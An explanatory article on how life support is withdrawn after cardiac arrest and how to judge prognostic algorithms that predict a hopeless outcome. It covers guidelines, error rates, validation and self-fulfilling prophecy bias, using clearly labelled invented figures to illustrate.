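# Responsibility for withdrawing life support when an algorithm predicts a hopeless outcome

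## How life support is withdrawn and where a prediction enters

Life support is treatment that replaces or sustains a vital function. Examples include mechanical ventilation, dialysis, and drugs that maintain blood pressure. Withdrawal means stopping this treatment in the expectation that the patient will die. It differs from withholding, where the team never starts a treatment, and from active euthanasia, where a doctor gives a drug to end life. In much of the world, withdrawal is an ordinary part of intensive care. The patient is usually unconscious, so other people have to judge what the patient would have wanted and predict what will happen if treatment continues.

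Doctors have long made that forecast from experience and bedside tests. Prognostic models, which use statistics or machine learning to estimate the chance of a future outcome, can now make it too. The forecast matters most after cardiac arrest, because a team may restart the heart within minutes and then wait days to learn how badly the lack of oxygen has injured the brain. According to *Part 11*, the American Heart Association's 2025 guideline on care after cardiac arrest, most deaths from brain injury in these patients occur after life support is withdrawn because of a predicted poor neurological outcome. An error in the forecast can therefore lead to the death of a patient who might have recovered.

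### From admission to comfort care

Emergency doctors, intensive care doctors and nurses, and often cardiologists treat the patient first. Under the 2025 guidelines of Resuscitation Council UK, they secure the airway, ventilate, keep oxygen and blood pressure within set limits, look for the cause of the arrest with scans and coronary angiography, and prevent fever in patients who stay comatose. None of this requires a neurological forecast. Some patients die at this stage whatever the state of their brain. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 2,391 patients at one American centre who were unresponsive after resuscitation, 564 died of organ failure or a second arrest. The median time to death from organ failure was 15 hours.

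For the others the team waits. Sedatives and muscle relaxants can make a recovering patient look hopeless, and after an arrest the body may clear these drugs slowly while the injured brain reacts to them more strongly. Doctors and nurses therefore examine the patient every day and interrupt sedation to check the patient's underlying condition. Elmer and colleagues report that, among patients who regained consciousness and left hospital alive, half woke within 47 hours of the arrest, but a quarter took longer than 91 hours. Where teams withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome, half of the withdrawals came within 76 hours and a quarter within 37. Teams were therefore stopping treatment at a time when other patients had yet to wake. This does not prove that the patients whose treatment was stopped would have woken, since their injuries were on the whole worse.

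Forming the prognosis brings in more specialists: someone to read the brain-wave recording (EEG), someone experienced in brain imaging, usually a neurologist. Resuscitation Council UK advises considering a prognosis once at least 72 hours have passed since the heart restarted, if the patient is still not awake and obeying commands. After ruling out drugs and other confounders, the team may conclude that a poor outcome is likely when it finds two or more of these signs:

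- no pupil reflex and no corneal reflex (the blink when something touches the eye);
- no response in the cortex, on either side, to electrical stimulation of a nerve in the arm;
- an EEG that is almost flat, or that alternates between bursts and silence;
- a high blood level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that leaks from damaged nerve cells;
- prolonged jerking of the muscles (status myoclonus) in the first 72 hours;
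- widespread injury from lack of oxygen on a brain scan.

The rule requires two signs because no single sign is always right. The American Heart Association also calls for several kinds of test, but it counts the waiting period from a later point. It considers it reasonable to interpret the results together at least 72 hours after the patient has returned to normal temperature and come off sedatives. If the team has cooled the patient, that usually means five days or more after the arrest.

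Meanwhile the team has to learn what the patient would have wanted, which a scan cannot show. An advance directive may settle it. More often the information comes from a surrogate, the relative or other person who speaks for a patient unable to decide. The American guideline recommends that doctors meet surrogates early and regularly and be open about how long the uncertainty will last. Interviewed for *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy* (Kusterbeck, 2025), the ethicist Stuart Finder suggests asking the family what matters to the patient, how much burden the patient would accept for a minimally acceptable result, and what chance of success would be enough.

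Resuscitation Council UK advises teams to discuss withdrawal separately from the assessment of neurological prognosis, and to weigh the patient's age, other illnesses, other organs' condition and preferences as well as the brain injury. In practice, the prognosis strongly influences the decision. According to *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025), most surrogates in the United States choose to continue life support when doctors see a good chance of recovery, and most choose withdrawal when doctors believe the patient will never wake. Who has the legal authority to decide varies by country.

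The reasons clinicians record for limiting treatment support the same conclusion. Martin-Loeches, Sprung and colleagues (2025), in *End-of-life decision disparities according to the gross national income*, analysed these reasons across 10,547 deaths in intensive care, with more than one reason allowed per patient. Clinicians cited failure to respond to maximal therapy in 46% of all the deaths, poor quality of life in 32%, a neurological reason in 29%, a request from the family in 17% and a request from the patient in 9%. Because these are clinicians' own entries and cover withholding as well as withdrawal, they cannot establish whose view was decisive. They do suggest that the decision usually involved a medical judgement, which a prognostic model can alter.

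After a decision to withdraw, the aim of care changes to comfort. Doctors and nurses stop the ventilator, dialysis or the drugs that support blood pressure, but continue to treat pain and distress. In the deaths that Martin-Loeches and colleagues studied, teams withdrew blood-pressure drugs in 14% of cases and mechanical ventilation in 11%, but sedation or pain relief in under 2%. Resuscitation Council UK recommends a structured move to palliative care and, where the law permits, considering organ donation.

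### How common withdrawal is, and how much it varies

The widest count comes from *Variations in end-of-life practices in intensive care units worldwide (Ethicus-2)* (2021), which covers 87,951 admissions to 199 units in 36 countries, with data from 2015 and 2016. Of these patients, 12,850 died or had some limit on their life support. Teams withdrew treatment from 4,680, or 36% of that group and roughly one in twenty of all admissions, and withheld it from 44% of the group. One in five patients with a limit on treatment survived their hospital stay, but many of the patients in that count had only had treatment withheld. Survival was much rarer after withdrawal on neurological grounds. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication*, a before-and-after study using local data from the Australian and New Zealand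 intensive care registry, covers 69 such withdrawals after cardiac arrest between 2022 and 2026, and 68 of the patients died in hospital.

Those 69 came from 321 admissions after an arrest outside hospital, or 21%. At the American centre that Elmer and colleagues studied, the share was 36% (867 of 2,391). The real gap is smaller, because the American figure excludes patients who were already responsive. The rate is lower among very old patients in general intensive care. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study of 5,021 people aged 80 or over in 21 European countries, 12% of whom had treatment withdrawn.

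The frequency of withdrawal varies widely by region. Among patients in Ethicus-2 who died or had treatment limited, withdrawal accounted for 53% in Northern Europe and 46% in Australia and New Zealand, against 13% in Africa and 6% in Latin America. Martin-Loeches and colleagues grouped deaths by national income and found withdrawal in 43% of deaths in high-income countries, 17% in upper-middle-income countries and 11% in lower-middle-income countries. The last figure is based on only 157 deaths, and no low-income country took part. Wealth probably doesn't explain all of the variation, since the earlier Ethicus study, which *End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit* summarises, covered 17 countries in and around Europe and found withdrawal ranging from 5% to 69%.

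Hospitals differ too, even for the same kind of injury. *Treatment‐Limiting Decisions in Neurointensive Care* reports that in a European study of traumatic brain injury, the share of intensive care deaths with a recorded decision to limit treatment ranged from 0% to 96% across hospitals. Some of that range probably reflects how hospitals record such decisions and which patients they receive. Kusterbeck describes an American analysis in which Ayham Alkhachroum, a neurologist at the University of Miami, and his colleagues trained machine-learning models on 155,639 trauma patients to predict whether the team would withdraw life support. The three most useful predictors were the patient's age, a score for level of consciousness in the emergency department, and the hospital's own rate of withdrawal. Unrecorded differences between patients could still explain part of the hospital effect, but local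 habit seems to matter independently of how ill the patient is. The same prediction could easily lead one hospital to withdraw life support and another to continue treatment for a week longer.

### Futility and the time-limited trial

Doctors often call treatment futile when they think it should stop, but the word covers two judgements that need different evidence. *Medical futility and its challenges* (Aghabarary and Dehghan Nayeri, 2016) reviewed 89 articles and found that the most cited definitions come from the American physician Lawrence Schneiderman and his colleagues.

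A treatment is quantitatively futile if it is too unlikely to benefit the patient. Under Schneiderman's test, doctors should regard a treatment as futile if it has been useless in the last 100 cases, which the review gives as a chance of success below 1%. The review's example is trying to save an elderly patient with end-stage cirrhosis and severe organ failure. A treatment with a higher chance of success could also meet the 100-case test. If it worked in 3% of patients, it would still fail 100 times in a row about one time in twenty.

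A treatment is qualitatively futile when the quality of life it would secure is too poor. Schneiderman and his colleagues call a treatment futile in this sense if it merely preserves permanent unconsciousness or cannot end the patient's dependence on intensive care. A resuscitation that restores the heartbeat has worked physiologically, but it may still count as futile if it leaves the patient in a vegetative state. Aghabarary and Dehghan Nayeri found no clear answer in the literature on where to draw the line or who has the authority to do so.

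A prognostic model informs the quantitative judgement by estimating chances, but it also involves a judgement about quality of life, because someone has to decide which outcomes count as poor. The American Heart Association notes that most studies define a good outcome as independence, while some define it as recovery of consciousness. Elmer and colleagues counted patients who left hospital conscious but dependent on others as having a good outcome, because most patients improve over the following months. Many other studies assess patients at three or six months and count the same state as a poor outcome. Two models could therefore predict the same state for a patient, with one labelling it good and the other poor.

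Where neither kind of futility is clear, the team can propose a time-limited trial. The team names in advance the signs that would count as improvement or decline, continues treatment for an agreed period, and then reviews the signs with the surrogate. For a comatose patient, this might mean five more days on the ventilator without sedatives, with obeying a spoken command counted as improvement and failure of further organs as decline. The American guideline accepts continued observation and repeated assessment when test results conflict. A time-limited trial adds an end date and a purpose that the family knows about. The prediction also doesn't need to be as accurate, because the team uses it only to set the terms of a review.

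### Four kinds of output

The phrase "an algorithm that predicts a hopeless outcome" covers several kinds of output, which in 2026 are at very different stages of use.

Doctors routinely use severity scores such as APACHE III, which combines measurements from the first day in intensive care with age and chronic illness into a single number that is higher for sicker patients. Researchers use these scores to check that the groups they compare were equally ill. Many scores also give a risk of death, but May Hua, an intensive care researcher at Columbia University, told Kusterbeck that a predicted risk of 80% to 90% does little to change whether a family wants life support withdrawn.

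The ICH score grades bleeding within the brain. Its creators meant it to help clinicians communicate about severity and discouraged its use for prognosis at the bedside, but Nina Massad, a neurologist at the University of Miami, says clinicians use it that way anyway. In a study of 12,426 stroke patients, she and her colleagues found that higher scores were associated with more withdrawal of life support, including early withdrawal. That association alone cannot show that the score led to the decisions, because patients with larger bleeds have both higher scores and worse prospects. Massad worries that it sometimes does, and that doctors also treat high-scoring patients less aggressively from the start. If so, a prediction can affect care well before the formal prognosis.

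A more ambitious model predicts an individual patient's outcome. It takes the patient's findings and estimates, say, a 4% chance of waking and leaving hospital alive. Schoeffer and colleagues describe substantial interest in such models for cardiac arrest, in the hope that they will make forecasts earlier and more accurate, but they are still largely confined to research. The signs that Resuscitation Council UK accepts in 2025 come from examinations, recordings, blood tests and scans, and none comes from a machine-learning model. *Treatment‐Limiting Decisions in Neurointensive Care* warns that prognostic algorithms often fail when researchers test them on patients from elsewhere, and that they are hard to apply to individuals.

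A recommendation favours an action, such as "consider withdrawal" or "continue and reassess in three days". To produce one, someone must first decide how small a chance of recovery is still worth pursuing, and how much burden on the patient is acceptable in pursuing it. Neither the British nor the American guideline gives software the role of making recommendations after cardiac arrest. Decision support for such choices, including a system from Amsterdam, is at the research stage.

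The last kind of output concerns the patient's values. A preference predictor estimates what treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. It might estimate, for example, that the patient would probably have refused months on a ventilator. It is also a research proposal, and it does not predict whether the patient will wake.

Some models that look similar have other purposes. Developers have built mortality models to prompt earlier conversations about palliative care. A false alarm there may distress a patient or dampen hope, but it does not in itself stop any treatment. Alkhachroum's models predict what clinicians will do, and he sees them as useful for auditing, for instance to check whether a hospital withdraws life support unusually early. He warns against applying them to individual cases: "The models predict what is likely to happen, not what ought to happen."

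### An invented case

The following patient and model are invented. A 62-year-old woman has a cardiac arrest, and a resuscitation team restarts her heart. Four days later she is still comatose and on a ventilator. Her hospital runs a prognostic model, which flags her record with the words "poor outcome expected". The model's developers defined a poor outcome as death, lasting unconsciousness or severe disability.

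The invented hospital is ahead of the guidelines in running such a model at all. The flag is a prediction about an individual patient, expressed as a phrase because her estimated probability crossed a cut-off. It is not a recommendation, although a busy team could easily read it as one, and it includes no information about what she would have wanted. It also does not distinguish between death and survival with a severe disability, which she might have accepted.

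The timing is also open to dispute. At about 96 hours, she is past the British minimum of 72 hours after the heart restarts. The American minimum depends on her temperature and her drugs. If she was at normal temperature throughout and her sedatives stopped 36 hours after the arrest, she reaches that minimum at 108 hours, about 12 hours after the flag appeared. If the team had cooled her, she would probably reach it later.

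Her doctors now have to decide what to tell her family and what to propose. Does the flag justify withdrawing life support? If they withdraw it and she dies, who is responsible for the decision?

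## Checking how often the model is wrong about a hopeless outcome

Before the invented patient's doctors act on the flag, they need to know how often the model flags someone who would have recovered. Developers estimate this by running a finished model on patients whose outcomes they already know. The test of the invented model included 500 patients who were comatose after cardiac arrest, of whom 300 had a poor outcome and 200 had a good one. These figures are also invented.

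| | Poor outcome | Good outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 2 | 182 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 198 | 318 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 500 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a poor outcome whom the model flags, here 180 of 300, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of patients with a good outcome whom it flags, here 2 of 200, or 1%. Many papers give specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false positive rate, or 99% here.

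Both measures start from the outcome, which nobody knows on the fourth day. The doctors know only that the model has flagged this woman, and they want to know how many flagged patients recover. In this test, 2 of 182 did, or 1.1%. The other 98.9% had a poor outcome, and this share is called the positive predictive value. The false positive rate and the share of flagged patients who recover are easy to confuse here because they are almost equal, but they can differ widely in another hospital.

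The model misses 120 patients with a poor outcome, but they stay on treatment while the team keeps assessing them. A false positive is more serious because it can lead to the death of someone who would have recovered. For that reason, the American Heart Association calls specificity the most important property of a test that predicts an unfavourable outcome.

### Accuracy and the area under the curve

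Developers often report overall accuracy first, which is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly. The invented model is right about 180 patients with a poor outcome and 198 with a good one, so its accuracy is 378 in 500, or 76%. A second invented model flags 240 of the 300 patients with a poor outcome and 62 of the 200 with a good one. It is also right about 378 patients, but 62 of the 302 patients it flagged recovered, or about one in five, compared with 2 of 182 for the first model. The two models have the same accuracy because accuracy counts a missed poor outcome and a false positive as equal errors.

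The area under the curve, or AUC, has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show the error rate at the one cut-off a hospital uses. Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the model flags a patient. Lowering the cut-off catches more poor outcomes but wrongly flags more patients who would recover. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a poor outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient with a good one. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

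*cEEG and rEEG detection rates of prognostic indicators in cardiac arrest patients*, a meta-analysis of brain-wave recordings, shows that the area under the curve is not enough to work out how often a test wrongly predicts a poor outcome. Routine recordings, which are short, had an area of 0.75, against 0.85 for continuous monitoring. Yet across eight studies the routine recordings had a specificity of 97%, so they wrongly pointed to a poor outcome in about 3% of patients who did well. That 3% is a rough average, because results varied considerably between studies.

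High sensitivity can mislead in the same way. Among 821 comatose patients from a large international trial, the EEG did not react to sound or pain in 79% of those with a poor outcome, but also in 40% of those with a good one. *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025* (Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues, 2025), on which the British guideline draws, no longer recommends using that sign to predict a poor outcome.

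### How certain the 1% is

Two false positives among 200 patients is a small count, and another 200 patients might have produced none or five. The 95% confidence interval for the invented model runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the test is reasonably compatible with any true false positive rate in that range. Only patients who recovered help to narrow the interval, so adding a thousand patients who died would enlarge the sample without reducing the uncertainty about false positives.

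*Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* (Doerrfuss, Kowski and colleagues, 2021) reports a Berlin study of EEGs recorded 5 to 14 days after cardiac arrest in 127 patients who had been off continuous sedation for at least a day. The researchers counted death or a vegetative state at discharge from intensive care as an unfavourable outcome, so the favourable group included people with severe disability. An almost flat EEG was present in 17 of the 55 patients with an unfavourable outcome and in 1 of the 72 others. The false positive rate was therefore 1.4%, close to the invented model's 1%, but with so few patients the confidence interval reached 9%. Of the 18 patients with an almost flat EEG, 1 (5.6%) had a favourable outcome.

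That patient was a 67-year-old woman whose arrest followed a blood clot in the lung. Her doctors had stopped her sedatives four and a half days before the recording, so a lingering drug effect seems an unlikely explanation. The same study found no false positives for a missing cortical response to nerve stimulation, but the interval still extended to 6%. A reported "0% false positive rate" means only that the error didn't occur among the patients tested.

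Nolan and colleagues say there is no consensus on how low the false positive rate should be, and they cite a survey of 640 healthcare providers in which 51% put the acceptable rate for withdrawing life support at 0.1%. Hardly any study could demonstrate a rate that low, because bringing the upper end of the confidence interval down to 0.1% would take about 3,700 patients who recovered, with no false positives among them. A 2014 European advisory statement used a more attainable standard to identify the most robust single predictors, requiring the upper end to be below 5%. The invented model meets the European standard but falls well short of the survey's, since even the lower end of its interval is about 0.1%.

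### The same model in another hospital

Suppose a second hospital receives mostly patients whose hearts restarted within minutes, so only 100 in 500 have a poor outcome. A third receives mostly patients with long arrests, so 400 in 500 have a poor outcome. At both hospitals, the model still has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Patients with a poor outcome | Correct flags | False positives | Flagged patients who recover |
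|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 500 | 240 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 300 of 500 (the original test) | 180 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 100 of 500 | 60 | 4 | 6.3% |

The share of flagged patients who recover is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*], where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the share of patients with a poor outcome. The share who recover rises when fewer patients have a poor outcome, because there are fewer correct flags and more people who could be falsely flagged. If the true false positive rate is 3.6%, the upper end of its interval, about 14 of the 74 flagged patients at the hospital with 100 poor outcomes would recover, or nearly one in five.

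This calculation favors the model because it assumes that the error rates stay the same, and they may not. Nolan and colleagues describe a study of 845 patients in which each hospital read its own EEGs. The most ominous patterns (an almost flat recording, or one that alternates between bursts and silence) had a specificity of only 93%, so 7% of patients with a good outcome had one of them. In other studies, an almost flat recording after 24 hours had a false positive rate of around 0.4%. The European group suspects that hospitals applied the criteria imperfectly. A machine-learning model removes some of that variation between readers, but it can still be affected by differences in recording equipment and sedation practices.

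Using a model at a different hospital can also worsen its calibration, which is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 patients given a 97% risk of a poor outcome will have one. If only 90 do, ten patients avoid one, rather than the predicted three. The area under the curve doesn't detect this error, because the model may still rank the patients in the right order. Hospitals therefore need to compare predicted risks with actual outcomes, particularly for the highest predicted risks, where decisions about withdrawing life support are made.

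The 1.1% is an average over everyone the model flagged. A patient whose risk is just above the cut-off probably has a better chance than one whose risk is far above it, but the model reports "poor outcome expected" for both. Doctors should therefore ask for the patient's underlying probability and for evidence that it is calibrated in similar patients.

### What the guidelines require

The European and American guidelines both call for several kinds of test because combining them reduces the chance of wrongly predicting a poor outcome. If two tests each wrongly indicate a poor outcome in 1% of patients who recover, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1 in 10,000 of those patients. The actual benefit is smaller because the errors overlap. For instance, leftover sedation can suppress both the EEG and the corneal reflex.

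The evidence for combining unfavourable signs is fairly good. In one study that Nolan and colleagues cite, an older step-by-step rule had a false positive rate of 7% (interval 1% to 18%), while a rule requiring two unfavourable signs had none (0% to 8%). The numbers were small, and the intervals overlap. Three larger studies, totalling 1,791 patients, then tested the 2021 European rule and found no false positives, with intervals reaching 3.7%. The rule can still be wrong, however. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* followed patients for 12 months and excluded anyone whose treatment stopped in the first four weeks. One patient with two unfavourable signs, absent eye reflexes and an ominous EEG, had a good outcome.

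Because of this caution, many patients get no clear prognosis. The 2021 rule left almost half of patients in an indeterminate group, and 21% of that group recovered in the validation studies. Patients who do not meet the criteria for a poor outcome may therefore still have one. Likewise, 120 of the 318 patients the invented model did not flag had a poor outcome.

Part of the minimum wait is for sedatives to clear, and Nolan and colleagues suggest allowing at least five half-lives of the slowest-clearing drug. That is about a day for propofol, a short-acting sedative with a half-life of 2.3 to 4.7 hours, and much longer if the kidneys or liver are failing. Each test also has its own minimum wait. The Europeans accept the nerve-stimulation test from 24 hours, whereas the American Heart Association asks for 48.

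Some signs of a poor outcome fade with time, so doctors who wait may miss them. According to *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, a review of how each sign changes over time, at 12 hours the ominous EEG patterns are present in about 50% of patients who go on to have a poor outcome, falling to 30% at 24 hours and 20% at 36 hours. But in the first 24 hours, a fair number of patients who later do well also have these patterns. The Europeans therefore let doctors record the EEG early but wait before drawing a conclusion from it.

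Some researchers hope to predict outcomes sooner. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* sets out the plan for EARLY-NEURO, an international study that will test whether EEG, brain scans and a blood marker can separate good from poor outcomes at 24 hours. The study counts a patient who recovers after an indeterminate result as a true negative, as if the test had been right. That is fair if an indeterminate result leads the team to keep treating, but it means a test can achieve a very low false positive rate by rarely giving a definite result.

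An unfavourable sign predicts a poor outcome much less reliably when the patient also has a favourable sign. Nolan and colleagues cite two studies. In the first, 3% of patients with one unfavourable sign and no favourable one recovered, compared with 11% of those who had one of each. In the second, 104 of 2,245 patients had one unfavourable sign and at least one favourable sign, and 33 of the 104 had a good outcome at six months. The favourable signs include pulling away from pain, a normal level of neuron-specific enolase, a continuous EEG of normal voltage, and an MRI scan that shows no injury from lack of oxygen. The 2025 European guideline includes such signs in its procedure for the first time. *The neurological phoenix*, a review of that guideline, describes prolonged observation as the response to an indeterminate result. The American guideline also allows prolonged observation in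 such cases.

If the hypothetical patient pulled her hand away from a painful stimulus on the fifth day, the 1.1% figure would no longer apply to her, because it comes from all flagged patients, most of whom presumably did not respond that way.

The American guideline is more cautious about the individual signs than the European list might suggest. It says considering most of them "may be reasonable", always together with other tests, and it rates the overall certainty of the evidence as low. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, a separate guideline on how to counsel surrogates, also rated few predictors as reliable or even moderately reliable. A machine-learning model trained on the same tests starts from this evidence, which comes from studies with small samples and unblinded doctors.

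### Where software already has a place

Guidelines now include software for taking measurements. In the European ones, Nolan and colleagues advise doctors to check the pupils with an automated pupillometer if they have one. Some of these devices compute an index of pupil function with a proprietary algorithm. A pupillometer can detect a response in a very small pupil that a doctor with a penlight would miss, which prevents false positives. Nolan and colleagues are more cautious about automated EEG analysis. They think it may reduce subjectivity but want prospective studies in several hospitals first. They also see promise in software that measures brain swelling on CT scans, but note that there is no agreed best method yet.

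Each of these tools measures one sign, which the doctor then weighs with the others. The invented model instead combines findings into a prediction of the outcome, which is not one of the six signs on the European list. If the model used the EEG and the team also counted the EEG, it would be a mistake to count the prediction as one of the two signs the team needs, because the same evidence would be counted twice. The prediction is more useful as a reason to check whether the recognised signs agree with it.

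### What studies of machine-learning models have found

Most recent models for comatose patients after cardiac arrest use EEG. *Can artificial intelligence improve the diagnosis and prognosis of disorders of consciousness?*, a review of the field, describes neural networks that estimated the chance of a good outcome from five-minute stretches of EEG. Twelve hours after the arrest, the networks identified 58% of patients with a poor outcome without a false positive. This is interesting because twelve hours is too early for doctors to trust the ominous patterns they see by eye. The networks were only modestly more sensitive than those patterns (58% against roughly 50%), and the absence of false positives is stronger evidence if the test included many patients who recovered.

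Much of the newer work uses data from the 2023 PhysioNet challenge, a competition built on patients from seven academic hospitals in the United States and Europe. *Biaxialformer* (2025), for example, presents an EEG model that uses these recordings. A poor outcome here means death, a vegetative state or severe disability, as it does for the invented model. The training set has 607 patients, about 60% of the total, and another 30%, roughly 300 patients, are set aside for testing. Even if half of those 300 had recovered and a model made no false positives, the confidence interval for its false positive rate would still reach 2.4%. The collection is large for this field but too small to show that a model meets the 0.1% false positive rate that 51% of providers wanted.

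Researchers can also unintentionally make a model look more accurate than it is. *Preventing Data Leakage in EEG-Based Survival Prediction* (2026), a preprint, reports a form of data leakage that earlier work had overlooked in models built in several stages. Leakage means that information about the test patients reaches the model during training. In a two-stage design, for example, one network may first turn each five-minute slice of EEG into a short numerical summary, and a second network then predicts the outcome from the summaries. If the first network was trained on the test patients, those patients are no longer new to the model, and the measured error rate will be too low. The preprint proposes a remedy and reports better results than earlier approaches. More importantly, the false positive rates in older papers may be too low if their models had the same fault.

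The safest protection against this is external validation, in which researchers test the finished model on patients from hospitals that had no part in building it. Many studies don't take this step. One study that the review describes tested a network called EEGNet using cross-validation, which repeatedly divides the patients into new training and test groups. This reduces the chance that a lucky split makes the model look more accurate than it is, but if all the patients come from the same hospitals, it cannot show how the model performs elsewhere.

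*Artificial intelligence applied to post-resuscitation ECGs for early prognostication* describes a model that predicts neurological outcome from heart tracings made after resuscitation in Lombardy, Italy. The researchers held some tracings back to test the model, but they say it needs a larger test with tracings from other countries and a prospective study. They also left out how long the patient's heart had stopped and whether anyone witnessed the collapse, to see what the tracing alone could show. That is sensible for research, but a doctor at the bedside would want both facts included.

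Better reporting would make these models easier to judge. *The PALLI-AI Framework* (Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz, 2026) points to TRIPOD+AI, the general reporting guideline for prediction models, and proposes an additional checklist for tools used near the end of life. Developers would have to state whether a tool pushes towards comfort care or towards more treatment, and justify its thresholds in light of that direction. For a model like the invented one, the most useful addition would be the four counts from the first table, with the interval for the false positives.

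The hypothetical hospital can also run the model on its own past patients, without showing the results to anyone treating a patient, and count how many who recovered were flagged as hopeless. If 100 patients recovered and the model flagged none of them, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 3.6%, but the hospital would at least have ruled out a gross failure. Patients who died after withdrawal are harder to classify because, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, nobody can observe whether they would have recovered.

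## Checking whether past withdrawals distorted the model

The invented model's 1% false positive rate depends on the hospital's records being right about who could have recovered. When a patient dies after life support is withdrawn, the record shows a poor outcome even if the patient would have woken with more time. If the model flagged that patient, the death counts as a correct prediction. The hospital therefore has to count how many poor outcomes in the test were deaths after withdrawal, and estimate how much the false positive rate would change if some of those patients could have recovered.

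### How a prognosis fulfils itself

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that helps bring about the outcome it predicts. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, give the example of Hans, a fictional man of 62 in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His tests suggest severe brain damage, and his doctors expect his quality of life to be extremely poor if he regains consciousness at all. A doctor and the family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. Mertens and colleagues accept that this decision can be highly reasonable, but they worry that nobody can check afterwards whether the prognosis was right, because Hans dies after withdrawal either way.

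Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, sets out four conditions that a prediction must meet to fulfil itself. In Hans's case they work like this:

1. Credibility: someone believes the prediction enough to rely on it. Hans's family may believe it because they trust his doctor. With automated tools, staff may simply accept the result on a monitor without examining the pattern behind it, which Mertens calls default credibility.
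2. Employment: someone acts on the prediction, here by withdrawing life support.
3. Employment sensitivity: the action can affect the outcome. Rain falls whatever the forecast, but a patient on a ventilator depends on what the doctors do next.
4. Realisation: the predicted outcome happens because of the action. Hans dies, and death is a poor outcome.

Mertens calls the prophecy operative if Hans would have had a poor outcome anyway, because the prediction changed only how that outcome came about. The prophecy is transformative if he would have recovered, because the prediction turned a good outcome into a poor one. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, restricted it to predictions that start out false, which excludes the operative kind. Mertens's broader definition is more useful for judging a test. Doctors cannot tell which kind of prophecy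 a particular death involved, so if withdrawal followed a prediction, even a correct one is no evidence that the test works.

The opposite mistake, wrongly predicting recovery, is easy to see because the team continues treatment and the patient doesn't wake. Mertens and colleagues suspect that this imbalance makes doctors more pessimistic over time, because they regularly meet survivors in a condition the family finds unacceptable and never meet the people who would have recovered if treatment had continued. They don't measure this shift, but its direction is plausible.

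An old test's errors can also carry over into the evaluation of a new one, even if no doctor sees the new test's results. Suppose doctors withdraw life support because a nerve-stimulation test wrongly predicts a poor outcome. Researchers evaluating a new EEG model then find a poor outcome in the record, and if the model predicted one too, they count its prediction as correct.

### Correcting the invented model's error rate

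Suppose that 150 of the 300 poor outcomes in the invented model's test were deaths after withdrawal, and that the model had flagged 90 of those 150 patients. Suppose also that one in five of the 150 would have recovered with continued treatment, and that this share was the same among the flagged patients as among the others. Then 30 patients, 18 of them flagged, had the wrong outcome in the record. The corrected counts, which are as invented as the originals, are:

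| | Poor outcome | Good outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 162 | 20 | 182 |
| Not flagged | 108 | 210 | 318 |
| Total | 270 | 230 | 500 |

The false positive rate is now 8.7% (20 of 230) instead of 1%. Of the 182 flagged patients, 20 (11%) would have recovered. The sensitivity is still 60%, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

A few hidden recoveries are enough to change the result. The next table keeps the assumption that recovery would have been equally common among flagged and unflagged patients.

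| Share of the 150 who would have recovered | Hidden recoveries (flagged) | False positive rate | Flagged patients who would have recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (0) | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 30 | 5 (3) | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 15 (9) | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| 1 in 5 | 30 (18) | 8.7% | 11.0% |
| 2 in 5 | 60 (36) | 14.6% | 20.9% |

The assumption of equal shares is pessimistic about the model's accuracy. It implies that the model flagged 60% of the hidden recoveries (18 of 30), although it flagged only 1% of the recoveries that doctors observed. If it had flagged 1% of the hidden recoveries too, the false positive rate would have stayed at 1%.

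The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Doctors tend to stop treatment in the patients with the worst signs, and a model that uses the same signs will flag many of those patients, including some who would have recovered. But a model that predicts better than chance should flag a smaller share of the patients who would have recovered than of those who would not. If it flagged 6 of the 30, the false positive rate would be 3.5%, and 4.4% of flagged patients would have recovered.

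Leaving the 150 patients out of the test doesn't solve the problem. The false positive rate would still be 2 of 200. The share of flagged patients who recovered would rise from 2 of 182 (1.1%) to 2 of 92 (2.2%), with a confidence interval from about 0.3% to 7.6%. The hospital would do better to quote the 2.2%, because the 1.1% includes deaths after withdrawal as correct predictions. The 2.2% still describes only patients whose treatment continued, and they may have had better prospects.

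### How many patients might have recovered

Researchers can only estimate how many patients would have recovered with continued treatment. Elmer and colleagues asked a panel of 38 experts to assess 1,431 patients who died at the American centre after doctors limited or withdrew treatment. Many of these patients had failing organs or a second arrest. The experts saw a chance of recovery in 913 of the 1,431, or 63.8%.

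The share who would have recovered could be far below 63.8%. If each of the 913 had a 5% chance, about 46 would have recovered, or 3% of the whole group. If each had a 25% chance, about 228 would have, or 16%. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of the panel's ratings fell in the lowest categories, so the panel's average estimate was probably below one in five.

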